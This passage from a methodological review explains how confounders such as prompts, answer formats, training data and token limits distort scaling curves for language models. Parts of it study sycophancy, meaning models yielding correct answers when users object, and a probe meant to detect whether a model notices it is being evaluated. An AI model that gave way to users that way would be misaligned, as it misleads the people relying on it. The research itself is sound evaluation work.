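summed over the options. Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% gets 0.75. If the right option rises from 24% to 26% while its closest rival falls from 26% to 24%, accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score only improves from 0.77 to 0.73.

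The use of accuracy as the metric does not fully explain the jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In their study of 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp improvement between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP when they used the Brier score instead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve once training loss fell below a threshold. That analysis follows models through training and plots performance against loss, so it provides a different kind of evidence for the same finding.

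Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises a test used by Schaeffer and his co-authors, which requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median difference between consecutive scores. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap would be only 8.5 times the median difference, although most readers would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic and some translation tasks, on which discontinuities remain after a change of metric.

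Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Their results on an addition task fall into separate clusters, with some models doing much better than others. The clusters remain under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer. A scaling curve with one model per size could therefore show a jump because the larger model had a lucky seed.

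Schaeffer's account thus explains some jumps but not all, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes. A jump that disappears under a continuous metric is a poor basis for claims about a threshold in compute. If the jump remains, the analyst still has to consider other variables, including the answer format. Applying a continuous metric requires the probabilities the model gave to each option. If the evaluator saved only whether each answer was right, someone has to run the test again.

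### Plotting the residuals

The next check is to fit the curve and plot the residuals against each column of the table. If no important variable is missing, the residuals for each family, laboratory, year and scaffold should scatter around zero. If one laboratory's residuals are all above zero, its models or test settings probably differ from the rest. If a group's residuals start below zero and end above it, that suggests the group has a different slope, which is an interaction.

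Residuals can badly understate a confounder. In an invented example with four models, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and a new setting adds 12. The evaluator used the new setting only for the two largest models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | New setting | Score | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | no | 20 | 18.8 | +1.2 |
| 10²³ | no | 30 | 33.6 | −3.6 |
| 10²⁴ | yes | 52 | 48.4 | +3.6 |
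| 10²⁵ | yes | 62 | 63.2 | −1.2 |

The residuals average −1.2 for models under the old setting and +1.2 for models under the new one. This 2.4-point gap is only a fifth of the setting's real effect, because the slope of the line has absorbed the rest. Small residuals are therefore weak evidence that a setting doesn't matter, and the evidence is weaker the more closely the setting correlates with compute.

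### Adding the suspect to the regression

The fitted line in this example rises by 14.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the true gain is 10. The excess is omitted-variable bias, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Let E again be 1 under the new setting and 0 under the old one. With no interaction, the true relation is

score = a + b·log C + c·E

with b = 10 and c = 12. E tends to rise with compute, and a straight line can describe that tendency:

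E = j + k·log C + v

where v is the part of E that the line leaves unexplained. Replacing E in the first equation gives

score = (a + c·j) + (b + c·k)·log C + c·v

Because v is uncorrelated with log C, fitting scores to compute alone gives a slope of b + c·k. The bias is c·k, the effect of the setting times the slope of the setting on log compute.

We calculate k from each model's distance from the average. The distances are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for log C, and −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for E. The products of the pairs add up to 2, and the squared distances for log C add up to 5, so k is 2/5, or 0.4. The bias is 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 points, which is the difference between 14.8 and 10. It would be zero if the setting had no effect or did not vary with compute. It would be negative if the evaluator had given the better setting to the smaller models.

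The misleading line has an R² of about 0.97. If the evaluator had instead used the new setting for the two middle models, the scores would be 20, 42, 52 and 50. The fitted slope would be exactly 10, but R² would be only 0.78. The confounded curve fits better because the setting changes in step with compute, so the setting's effect looks like part of compute's effect. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out a hidden variable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got R² values above 0.9 both before and after they equalised the models' preparation for the test.

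Including E in the regression fixes this. With the four invented models, the regression then recovers 10 points for compute and 12 for the setting. But real scores contain noise, and separating two variables that rise together takes a lot of data. If each score is uncertain by 3 points, adding E increases the uncertainty in the slope from 1.3 to 3.0 points. The estimated effect of the setting is 12 points, give or take 6.7, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is still better to keep E and accept the wider uncertainty, because dropping it as "not significant" brings back the wrong slope.

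Ordinary regression also treats each model as independent evidence, but models in the same family share training data, developers and many unrecorded choices. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, are variants of a few base models. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each family as a group.

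Treating models from the same family as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty. Suppose 12 models come from three families of four, and half of the variation left unexplained by the fit is shared within families. For a variable that is the same across each family, as release date often is, the 12 models provide about as much information as five independent ones. Clustering standard errors by family corrects the stated uncertainty but does not remove bias in the estimate. The correction is also unreliable when there are only a few families.

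Release date is an obvious variable to add because it is almost always recorded. The regression then compares old and new models at equal compute, which measures how much scores changed over time but doesn't identify the cause. König and colleagues give the example of newer model families that need much less compute to reach a given score. Better architectures may be responsible, but over the same years developers also increasingly chose training data that suits the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided models at November 2023 because, from about then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instruction data to the main training run. This makes training data a plausible explanation for a difference between the two periods, but other things changed at about the same time.

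### When nobody recorded the variable

An analyst can't put an unknown prompt or data mix into a regression, but can often assume that it was similar for all models in a family. Giving each family its own intercept removes the effect of whatever its members share, so the slope comes from comparing larger and smaller models within families. If the two smaller models in the invented example belonged to one family and the two larger ones to another, family intercepts would give the right slope of 10 points, even if nobody had recorded the setting. The 12-point gap between the families would remain unexplained.

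Several research teams have built more elaborate versions of this idea, which combine many benchmarks and estimate the abilities behind the scores.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, uses 77 base models from 21 families and standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces each model's scores to a few numbers, which the paper treats as capabilities. The first accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. Each capability S then depends on compute within a family f:

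S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

Another equation uses an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a new task from these capabilities. Each family has its own slope θ_f and level ν_f, which together describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. Within families, the main capability followed log compute with an R² above 0.9. A fit using only models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The prediction didn't require GPT-4's training compute, because GPT-4's capabilities are calculated from its other benchmark scores.

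If a model scores far above what its other results predict, something specific to that benchmark may be responsible, such as a better prompt or training aimed at the test. A variable that raises all of a family's scores is harder to spot because it also raises the family's estimated efficiency. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main way developers improve this efficiency. So a family may look efficient because its developer prepared it well for this kind of test.

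Kearns raises a different objection, that principal component analysis treats measurement error in the benchmarks as if it were ability, so the estimated capabilities can fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. His alternative uses model size to help estimate capabilities and allows for error in each score. This method predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use a larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 285 models, 170 families and 12 benchmarks. They estimate four skills, which they tie to benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. For each skill,

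ability = family level + β₁·log(size) + β₂·log(tokens) + β₃·log(size)·log(tokens)

An S-shaped curve with a floor at the guessing rate converts abilities into scores. Fine-tuned models are treated as separate families from their base models, so the effects of fine-tuning can appear as differences in family level. For instance, the chat versions of Yi-1.5 were clearly better than the base versions at following instructions but differed little in the other skills.

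The skills depend on size and data in different ways:

| Skill | Effect of log size (standard error) | Effect of log training tokens (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.43 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.09) |
| Instruction following | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.09) |
| Common sense | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.38 (0.08) |
| Logical reasoning | 0.66 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.15) |

On a curve plotted against compute, a tenfold increase in parameters looks the same as a tenfold increase in tokens. By these estimates, mathematical skill gains more from extra tokens and common sense more from extra parameters. The balance between parameters and tokens is therefore a hidden variable on any compute axis. If developers started training smaller models on more tokens, mathematics scores would rise faster with compute than if they had kept the balance the same.

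Cai and colleagues also tested their predictions on models they had left out of the fit, though the fit included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the observed scores fell within the 95% prediction intervals, but the intervals were wide for GPQA and MuSR, two benchmarks where scores do not rise cleanly with size.

Two features of the framework limit what it can correct. All families share the same slopes, so it can't represent a hidden variable that helps large models in one family more than in another. Ruan's equations can, but Cai and colleagues argue that so many separate coefficients lead to poor predictions. The framework also assumes that family levels vary randomly around a common average, regardless of size and training data. With 170 families and only 285 models, much of the information about the slopes must come from comparing families. If newer families are both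 larger and better prepared for the tests, some of the gain from that preparation will still count as an effect of scale.

Hardy and colleagues ask how stable the slope is. They analyse over 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard with a mixed-effects model that lets both the average score and the effect of model size vary by architecture, benchmark, contributor and type of post-training. Before they controlled for size, differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, contributors for about 9%, architecture for 4% and post-training type for 2%. "Contributor" here covers who submitted a model, how well they documented it and any unrecorded training choices that go with the source.

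To measure the stability of the slope, they compare the square of the average slope with the variance of the slopes across all these groupings:

reliability = (average slope)² / ((average slope)² + variance of slopes)

The result is 0.53, which means the slopes vary by almost as much as their average. If they followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative, so a single slope for the whole leaderboard would be misleading. However, 30% of the instability comes from differences between benchmarks, which matter less to someone who plots only one benchmark.

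Hardy and colleagues also use individual answers to estimate a general ability shared by all six benchmarks, then relate it to model size while controlling for contributor and post-training. The resulting slope has a reliability of 0.97. They warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because one covers variation across the leaderboard and the other covers variation that remains after the controls. Even so, the general trend with size looks much more dependable than the trend on a particular test. For the part of the logical reasoning benchmark that general ability does not explain, the slope is close to zero and has a reliability of 0.05.

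The adjustment also changes which models look best. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did. An analyst who draws the performance frontier from the highest-scoring models therefore picks the points that depend most on these other variables.

### Variables that always change together

All these methods need some models for which the setting didn't improve along with compute. In the four-model example, the setting stayed the same from the first model to the second and from the third to the fourth, so the effect of compute was visible within each pair. If the evaluator had instead improved the setting at every step and scores had risen by 15 points each time, compute could account for all 15 points, for 10 with the setting adding 5, or for none. Every split fits the scores equally well, and family intercepts don't help if the setting also improves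 with size within each family.

The effects of release date and training data are often hard to separate. Developers add new kinds of data over time, rarely publish the exact mix, and seldom train a new model on an old mix. A term for release date captures the combined effect of everything that changed, but an analyst can't tell from public scores how much of it came from data. Adding more models from the same years makes the estimate of the combined effect more precise but doesn't help divide it. König and colleagues stress that analysts can adjust only for confounders they have observed. To judge whether any confounders remain, analysts need experiments or knowledge of how developers trained and tested the models.

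The missing comparison can require new training when the second variable is training data, but when it is an elicitation setting, running an old model under the new setting is often enough.

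## Re-running the test with different prompts and answer formats

Re-running a test with a different prompt or answer format requires access to the models and money for inference, but no training.

### Crossing prompts with models

The analyst first writes several prompts that a careful researcher might have chosen for the test, and fixes the list before seeing any scores. Absurd prompts would exaggerate how much the choice of prompt matters in practice, and near-copies of one prompt would understate it. Each prompt surrounds the same task text, and a program should confirm that this text is identical in every condition. Every model then answers every question under every prompt (a crossed design), so the analyst can compare prompts question by question and differences in question difficulty cancel out.

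The next step is to fit a separate curve for each prompt and compare the slopes as well as the average scores. In this invented example, four models take the same test under three prompts:

| Prompt | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Average | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 10 |
| B | 33 | 43 | 53 | 63 | 48 | 10 |
| C | 24 | 38 | 52 | 66 | 45 | 14 |

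A and B give the same slope, even though their averages differ. C has a similar average to A but favours large models.

### Building the missing condition

Two prompts usually differ in several ways, so a gap between their results doesn't show which feature caused it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding the condition that the original design left out, so that two features that changed together can vary separately.

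Fanous and colleagues (2025) built SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. They compared objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. On a set of mathematics problems, sycophancy was 61.75% with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and they attributed the gap to timing. They found no significant difference on medical questions.

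The early and late objections also differed in whether they always named an answer. A user who objects before hearing an answer has to propose one, so the early objection always did. At the two weakest of SycEval's four strength levels, the late objection only told the model that it was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that names an answer. Comparing it with the original late objection isolates the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early objection varies the timing while naming stays fixed.

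They measured how often the model's final answer matched the user's claim. The effects below are in percentage points, and the last column is the sum of the other two, which is the gap the original comparison would show.

| Model and answer format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early | Gap without the added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 | +31.4 |
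| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 | +15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 | +34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 | +12.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) | +20.8 |

In three of the five rows, the early objection had less effect once both objections named an answer. Without the added condition, all five rows would seem to confirm that early objections are more effective.

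In Llama's free-answer results, naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest levels, but only a few points at the two strongest, where the original late objection already named one. We would expect this pattern if naming an answer caused the gap.

The timing estimate is more confounded than the naming estimate because the early and late objections are still worded differently. In the multiple-choice version, the user asks why the proposed answer is right in the early objection, but tells the model it is wrong and asks if it is sure in the late one. The answers counted as matching the user's claim also include cases where the user was right. For Qwen3-4B on multiple choice, naming an answer made the model accept more corrections but did not make it abandon more correct answers. The audit covers one benchmark and three small open models, whereas Fanous and colleagues tested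 proprietary ones, so it doesn't show how much of their published gap came from naming.

Gupta and colleagues also varied whether the request for a fixed answer format, which automatic marking requires, appeared in the question or in the later objection. On the same 36 questions, moving the request into the question made Qwen2.5-3B abandon correct answers 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. Neither shift is firmly established on its own, but the difference between them is statistically significant (p = 0.0059).

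The two requests in that experiment were worded slightly differently. In the free-answer version, moving one sentence without rewording it lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made no meaningful difference for Qwen3-4B. So using the same prompt for every model can still favour some of them.

They sampled 20 answers to each question. A model that abandons its position in a fifth of its answers will usually keep it in its most likely answer, so recording only that answer could make the rate look like zero.

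### A slope that changes sign with the prompt

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a crossed design to study a trend with model size. The trend concerns a probe rather than task scores. A probe is a method for reading information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. This probe is meant to detect evaluation awareness, or whether the model internally registers that someone is testing it.

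Researchers build the probe by averaging the activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts that describe ordinary use, which gives a direction in activation space. They then use AUROC to measure how well this direction separates other prompts labeled "testing" from those labeled "deployment". AUROC is the chance that a random testing prompt lies further along the direction than a random deployment prompt, so 0.5 means no separation. The probe's score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 in any layer of the model.

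Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and put the same task text in all of them. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gives 36 versions of the probe. The main experiment applied these versions to four Qwen2.5 models, using a fixed set of 400 labelled prompts. The three versions below share an evaluation framing that describes a team of supervisors watching the session.

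| Ordinary use described as | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first version would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who used only the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 versions, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

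With only four models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 in size to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none of the three does. The −0.82 also depends entirely on the smallest model, since the other three have nearly equal scores. Noël found that every evaluation framing could produce both positive and negative correlations, depending on its partner, but calculated that noise alone would produce the same result 83% of the time.

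Noël therefore tested whether the slopes are reproducible by splitting the 400 labelled prompts into random halves 20 times and fitting all 36 slopes separately on each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776. The standard correction for using only half the data gives 2 × 0.776 / (1 + 0.776) = 0.874 for the full set. The slopes therefore depend mostly on the framings rather than on which labelled prompts Noël used.

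But both halves use the same four models. If one model responds unusually to one framing, that response will appear in both halves and look like a reliable slope. The check shows that the framing determines the trend across these four models, but not that the same trend would hold for other models of the same sizes.

Results from two more series of models partly resolve this. For six Qwen3 models, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to +1.00, with 67% positive. For four OLMo-2 models, they ranged from −0.84 to +1.00, with 83% positive. Every series had both positive and negative correlations, but the growing majority of positive ones suggests that the Qwen2.5 models are an extreme case.

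Another objection is that Noël designed the framings, so the wide range of correlations may reflect unusual choices. He replies that two published correlations fall inside the range, but this is weak evidence because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost every possible correlation. The framings in the table look like ones a researcher might write, but a fairer sample would come from published studies or from several people writing independently. The exact share of variation due to framing and the number of framings a study needs both depend on this set of framings.

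In the two published studies, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the probe's score rises with model size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found that it falls across 11. Noël attributes the disagreement to their prompts, but his experiment shows only that prompts could have caused it. The studies share only the Gemma and Llama families, and used different generations of both, so, as he says, their slopes were never directly comparable. He also found a possible error in the released data. Two files store layers and labelled prompts in the opposite order from the others, and whether a published trend is upward or downward depends on which order is right.

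Results also depend on details that published descriptions leave out. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis program that all fit the published description but differed, for instance, in which layers and tokens they included. The choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single source in that comparison. At one point in the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

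Task scores may be less fragile than the probe's scores. The testing prompts in the labelled set are mostly multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so word counts alone separate them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). When Noël scrambled the labels used to build a published version of the probe, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The probe may therefore measure differences in format more than evaluation awareness. Task scores are graded against an answer key and usually differ more between small and large models, so changing the prompt is less likely to reverse their slope.

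### How many prompts are enough

Noël divided the variation in the probe's scores among its sources. Only 0.8% came from stable differences between the four models. Much more came from the interaction between model and prompt, meaning that different prompts put the models in different orders. A reliability coefficient turns such figures into a recommended number of prompts:

reliability = M / (M + P/k + Q/n + R/(k·n))

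M is the variance between models, P is the variance from the interaction of model and prompt, Q is the variance from the interaction of model and test questions, and R is the remaining variance. The study uses k prompts and n equal blocks of questions. A reliability near 1 means that another set of prompts and questions would give nearly the same comparison between models. This reliability differs from the slope reliability that Hardy and colleagues calculated for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

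Suppose M is 1 and P is 9, and ignore the other two terms. With one prompt, reliability is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. With nine prompts, it is 1 / (1 + 9/9) = 0.5. Reaching the conventional target of 0.8 takes 36 prompts.

Suppose Q is also 1 and the test has one block of questions. Reliability with one prompt is then 1/11, or 0.09, and unlimited questions would raise it only to 0.10. Nine prompts with the original questions would raise it to 0.33. Adding questions averages out the luck of which questions the test contains, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the prompt, which is the same on every question.

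Noël estimated that reliability for the Qwen2.5 models was 0.018 with one prompt. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541, so adding prompts alone could not bring it to 0.8. About nine prompts would be enough to reach 0.8 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, and the OLMo-2 results give a figure of ten.

Nine is not a general rule. Reliability with one prompt was 0.07 for Qwen3 and 0.26 for OLMo-2, and all these estimates come from a handful of models. An analyst should therefore run a small pilot to estimate the variances for the test in question. Overlap between prompts also matters. Noël's 36 pairs reuse the same 12 framings, so treating them as 36 independent prompts would overstate their combined reliability at 0.63, when it is 0.26.

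The range of models also affects reliability. If the models in the invented example ran from very weak to very strong, so that M was 81, a single prompt would give a reliability of 0.9. The same prompt could therefore be adequate for a curve over many orders of magnitude of compute but nearly useless for ranking five similar frontier models.

The reliability formula measures only how well a study distinguishes between models, so a prompt that adds the same amount to every model's score doesn't change the reliability. High reliability also does not guarantee a precise slope, so for a scaling curve the analyst should report the spread of slopes across prompts as well. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, the average slope over nine independent prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

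### Multiple choice or free answers

Answer format can affect task scores as much as wording does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, February 2026, revised October 2026) tested five models on 220 questions, each asked with and without answer options. One method put each question directly to the model. The other sent the full question in three separate calls, then used a fourth to combine the answers. The choice of method made little difference, so the figures below average over both.

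| Test | With options | Without options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised the scores on the three safety tests and lowered the score on MMLU. The result for facts about AI is based on only ten questions.

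These changes don't come from the format alone, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the free answers. The study lacks a condition in which the same judge marks both forms. The BBQ result also shows how much answer processing matters. In the February version, Gringras reported a gap of 16.2 points, with a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. The revision raised that score to 94.3% and left the free-answer score unchanged, which removed more than two thirds of the gap.

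On the sycophancy test, the effect of format varied greatly between models. Removing the options added 32.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 2.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was best with options, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, while Opus was best without them, at 75.0% against 60.0%. On BBQ, every model scored at least 97.5% without options, so a scaling curve there would be almost flat whatever the models' real differences. The models come from different developers and do not form a series of increasing size, so these results show an interaction between format and model but not how a slope would change. (Evaluators can also keep the options and change how they score them, for example by comparing the probabilities of full answers instead of letters.)

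The main part of the study compared direct questions with three scaffolds, using six models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it from 75.9% to 68.6%. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call and combines the results.

That drop may not be an effect of the scaffold alone, because the scaffold also changed the answer format. When the model divided a question, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained options, but almost none of the calls that worked on the parts did. Only the final call included the options again.

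Gringras tested this explanation by adding the options back to every call, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with map-reduce | Correct with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
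| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across all rows, map-reduce lowered the number of correct answers by 173, and restoring the options raised it by 103, recovering about 60% of the loss. The share recovered is uncertain for individual models. For GPT-5.2, for example, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%.

In February, Gringras attributed 40–89% of the loss to format and the rest to real changes in safety. The October version drops this split because the prompts that restored the options also told the model to consider them, and that instruction may have helped or hurt. The experiment is still good evidence that missing options caused much of the loss for most of these models, but it doesn't show that the unrecovered part is a real decline in safety.

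Averages over models can hide such effects. On the sycophancy benchmark, the map-reduce scaffold changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

### Chain-of-thought prompts

Chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is the best-known case of a prompt changing the shape of a scaling curve. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) tested it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. With chain-of-thought prompts, OpenAI's Codex beat that average on 17 tasks and Google's PaLM on 10. On several tasks, scores barely rose with model size when models answered directly, but rose clearly when they reasoned first.

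On these tasks, scale helped only when models could work through the steps. An analyst with only the direct-answer results would have concluded that larger models were no better. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that scale doesn't help, unless the evaluator has also tried a prompt that asks for reasoning.

The effect can be much smaller for recent models. Gringras compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, BBQ and the test of facts about AI. Chain-of-thought changed accuracy by +5.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, +2.5 for Opus 4.6, +1.2 for Llama 4, +0.4 for GPT-5.2 and −0.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. With 200 questions, a score of 84% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

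The gains may be small because recent reasoning models, such as GPT-5.2, already reason before answering, which leaves the prompt little to add. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2 ran with its reasoning mode off and gained nothing either. The questions probably matter too, since they mostly test knowledge and careful reading, and the models already scored between 75% and 89% when they answered directly. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks, by contrast, require several steps, so the small gains here don't show that reasoning no longer matters for such tasks.

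When a curve includes both older models and reasoning models, the amount of reasoning varies even if every model gets the same direct-answer prompt, because the reasoning models reason anyway. The evaluator can also test the older models with a chain-of-thought prompt, and test the reasoning models with reasoning switched off where the developer allows it. If the slope changes when all the models reason, or when none of them do, the original slope partly reflected differences in reasoning, not just scale.

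## Re-running the test with different inference budgets

The choice of token limit can change the slope of a scaling curve, even when every model gets the same limit. In an invented example, an older model solves 30% of the tasks and a newer one 36% with a limit of 1 million tokens per task. With 10 million, the older model solves 32% and the newer one 50%. The gap grows from 6 points to 18 because the lower limit often stopped the newer model in the middle of useful work, while the older model had little use for the extra tokens.

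*More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares 80% time horizons on AISI's cybersecurity tasks at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. At that ratio, a horizon that doubles every 4 months with the lower limit would double every 2.5 months with the higher one. The exact figure is less certain than the direction, because AISI used a penalised fit, and METR's correction of its own fit showed that a penalty can steepen a trend.

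Part of the explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 cybersecurity and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled human needs, and found that the two rise roughly in proportion. A low token limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first, where newer models have the most to gain. The exact relation is still unsettled, since AISI's examples, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, imply that tokens rise more than proportionally with time.

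### Drawing the curve from one set of runs

An evaluator doesn't need a separate test for every limit. It is enough to run each attempt up to the highest affordable limit and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The score at any lower limit t is then

score(t) = attempts that succeeded within t tokens / all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens, and three of them succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 4 million tokens. The score is 20% at 500,000 tokens, 40% at 1 million and 60% at 5 million. All three scores come from the same attempts, so the differences between them can't be due to random variation between separate sets of runs.

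The two failures show only that success would have taken more than 10 million tokens, if it came at all. Statisticians call such observations censored, and *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats the tokens or steps an agent needs in this way. The curve doesn't measure performance at budgets beyond the limit, and models tested with different limits can be compared only up to the lowest limit.

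On question-and-answer tests, a model usually reasons first and answers once, so there is no earlier success to record. *LLM Complexity* (2026) instead describes generating one long piece of reasoning, up to 16,000 tokens, cutting it at several shorter lengths and asking the model to answer from each shortened version. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also derives its curves from one set of runs, for six reasoning models and limits from 1,000 tokens upwards. Tight limits hurt some models far more than others, and models that reason concisely tended to lose less, so a ranking under a tight limit partly measures how wordy the models are.

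Cutting long runs short can underestimate a model's performance at small token budgets. A model told it has only 100,000 tokens may explore less and answer sooner, while a run planned for 10 million tokens may have produced nothing by that point. A few new runs with the low limit stated in the prompt will show how large the underestimate is.

### Seven benchmarks with one scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, used this method on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each model made five attempts at every task in five benchmarks with feedback on its answers, and five more without feedback. The study also reuses AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which cover ten and five models respectively, all with feedback.

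All six models had the same simple scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool where the benchmark allows one, and reads the result. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary the model wrote. A model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. Another model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

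The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published limit to the study's limit. The ± figures show variation across models. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
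| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain understates its sensitivity to the budget, because its limit rose by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in the limit, it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. The usual limit of 7.3 million tokens is also a generous estimate. TerminalBench limits time rather than tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues converted its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, into tokens. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so models in published tests often have far fewer tokens.

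On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the variation in gains across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so the usual token limits hold some models back much more than others. Extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, at least with this scaffold.

The two cybersecurity benchmarks had the highest token limits. A set of 71 short hacking challenges allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, allowed 100 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

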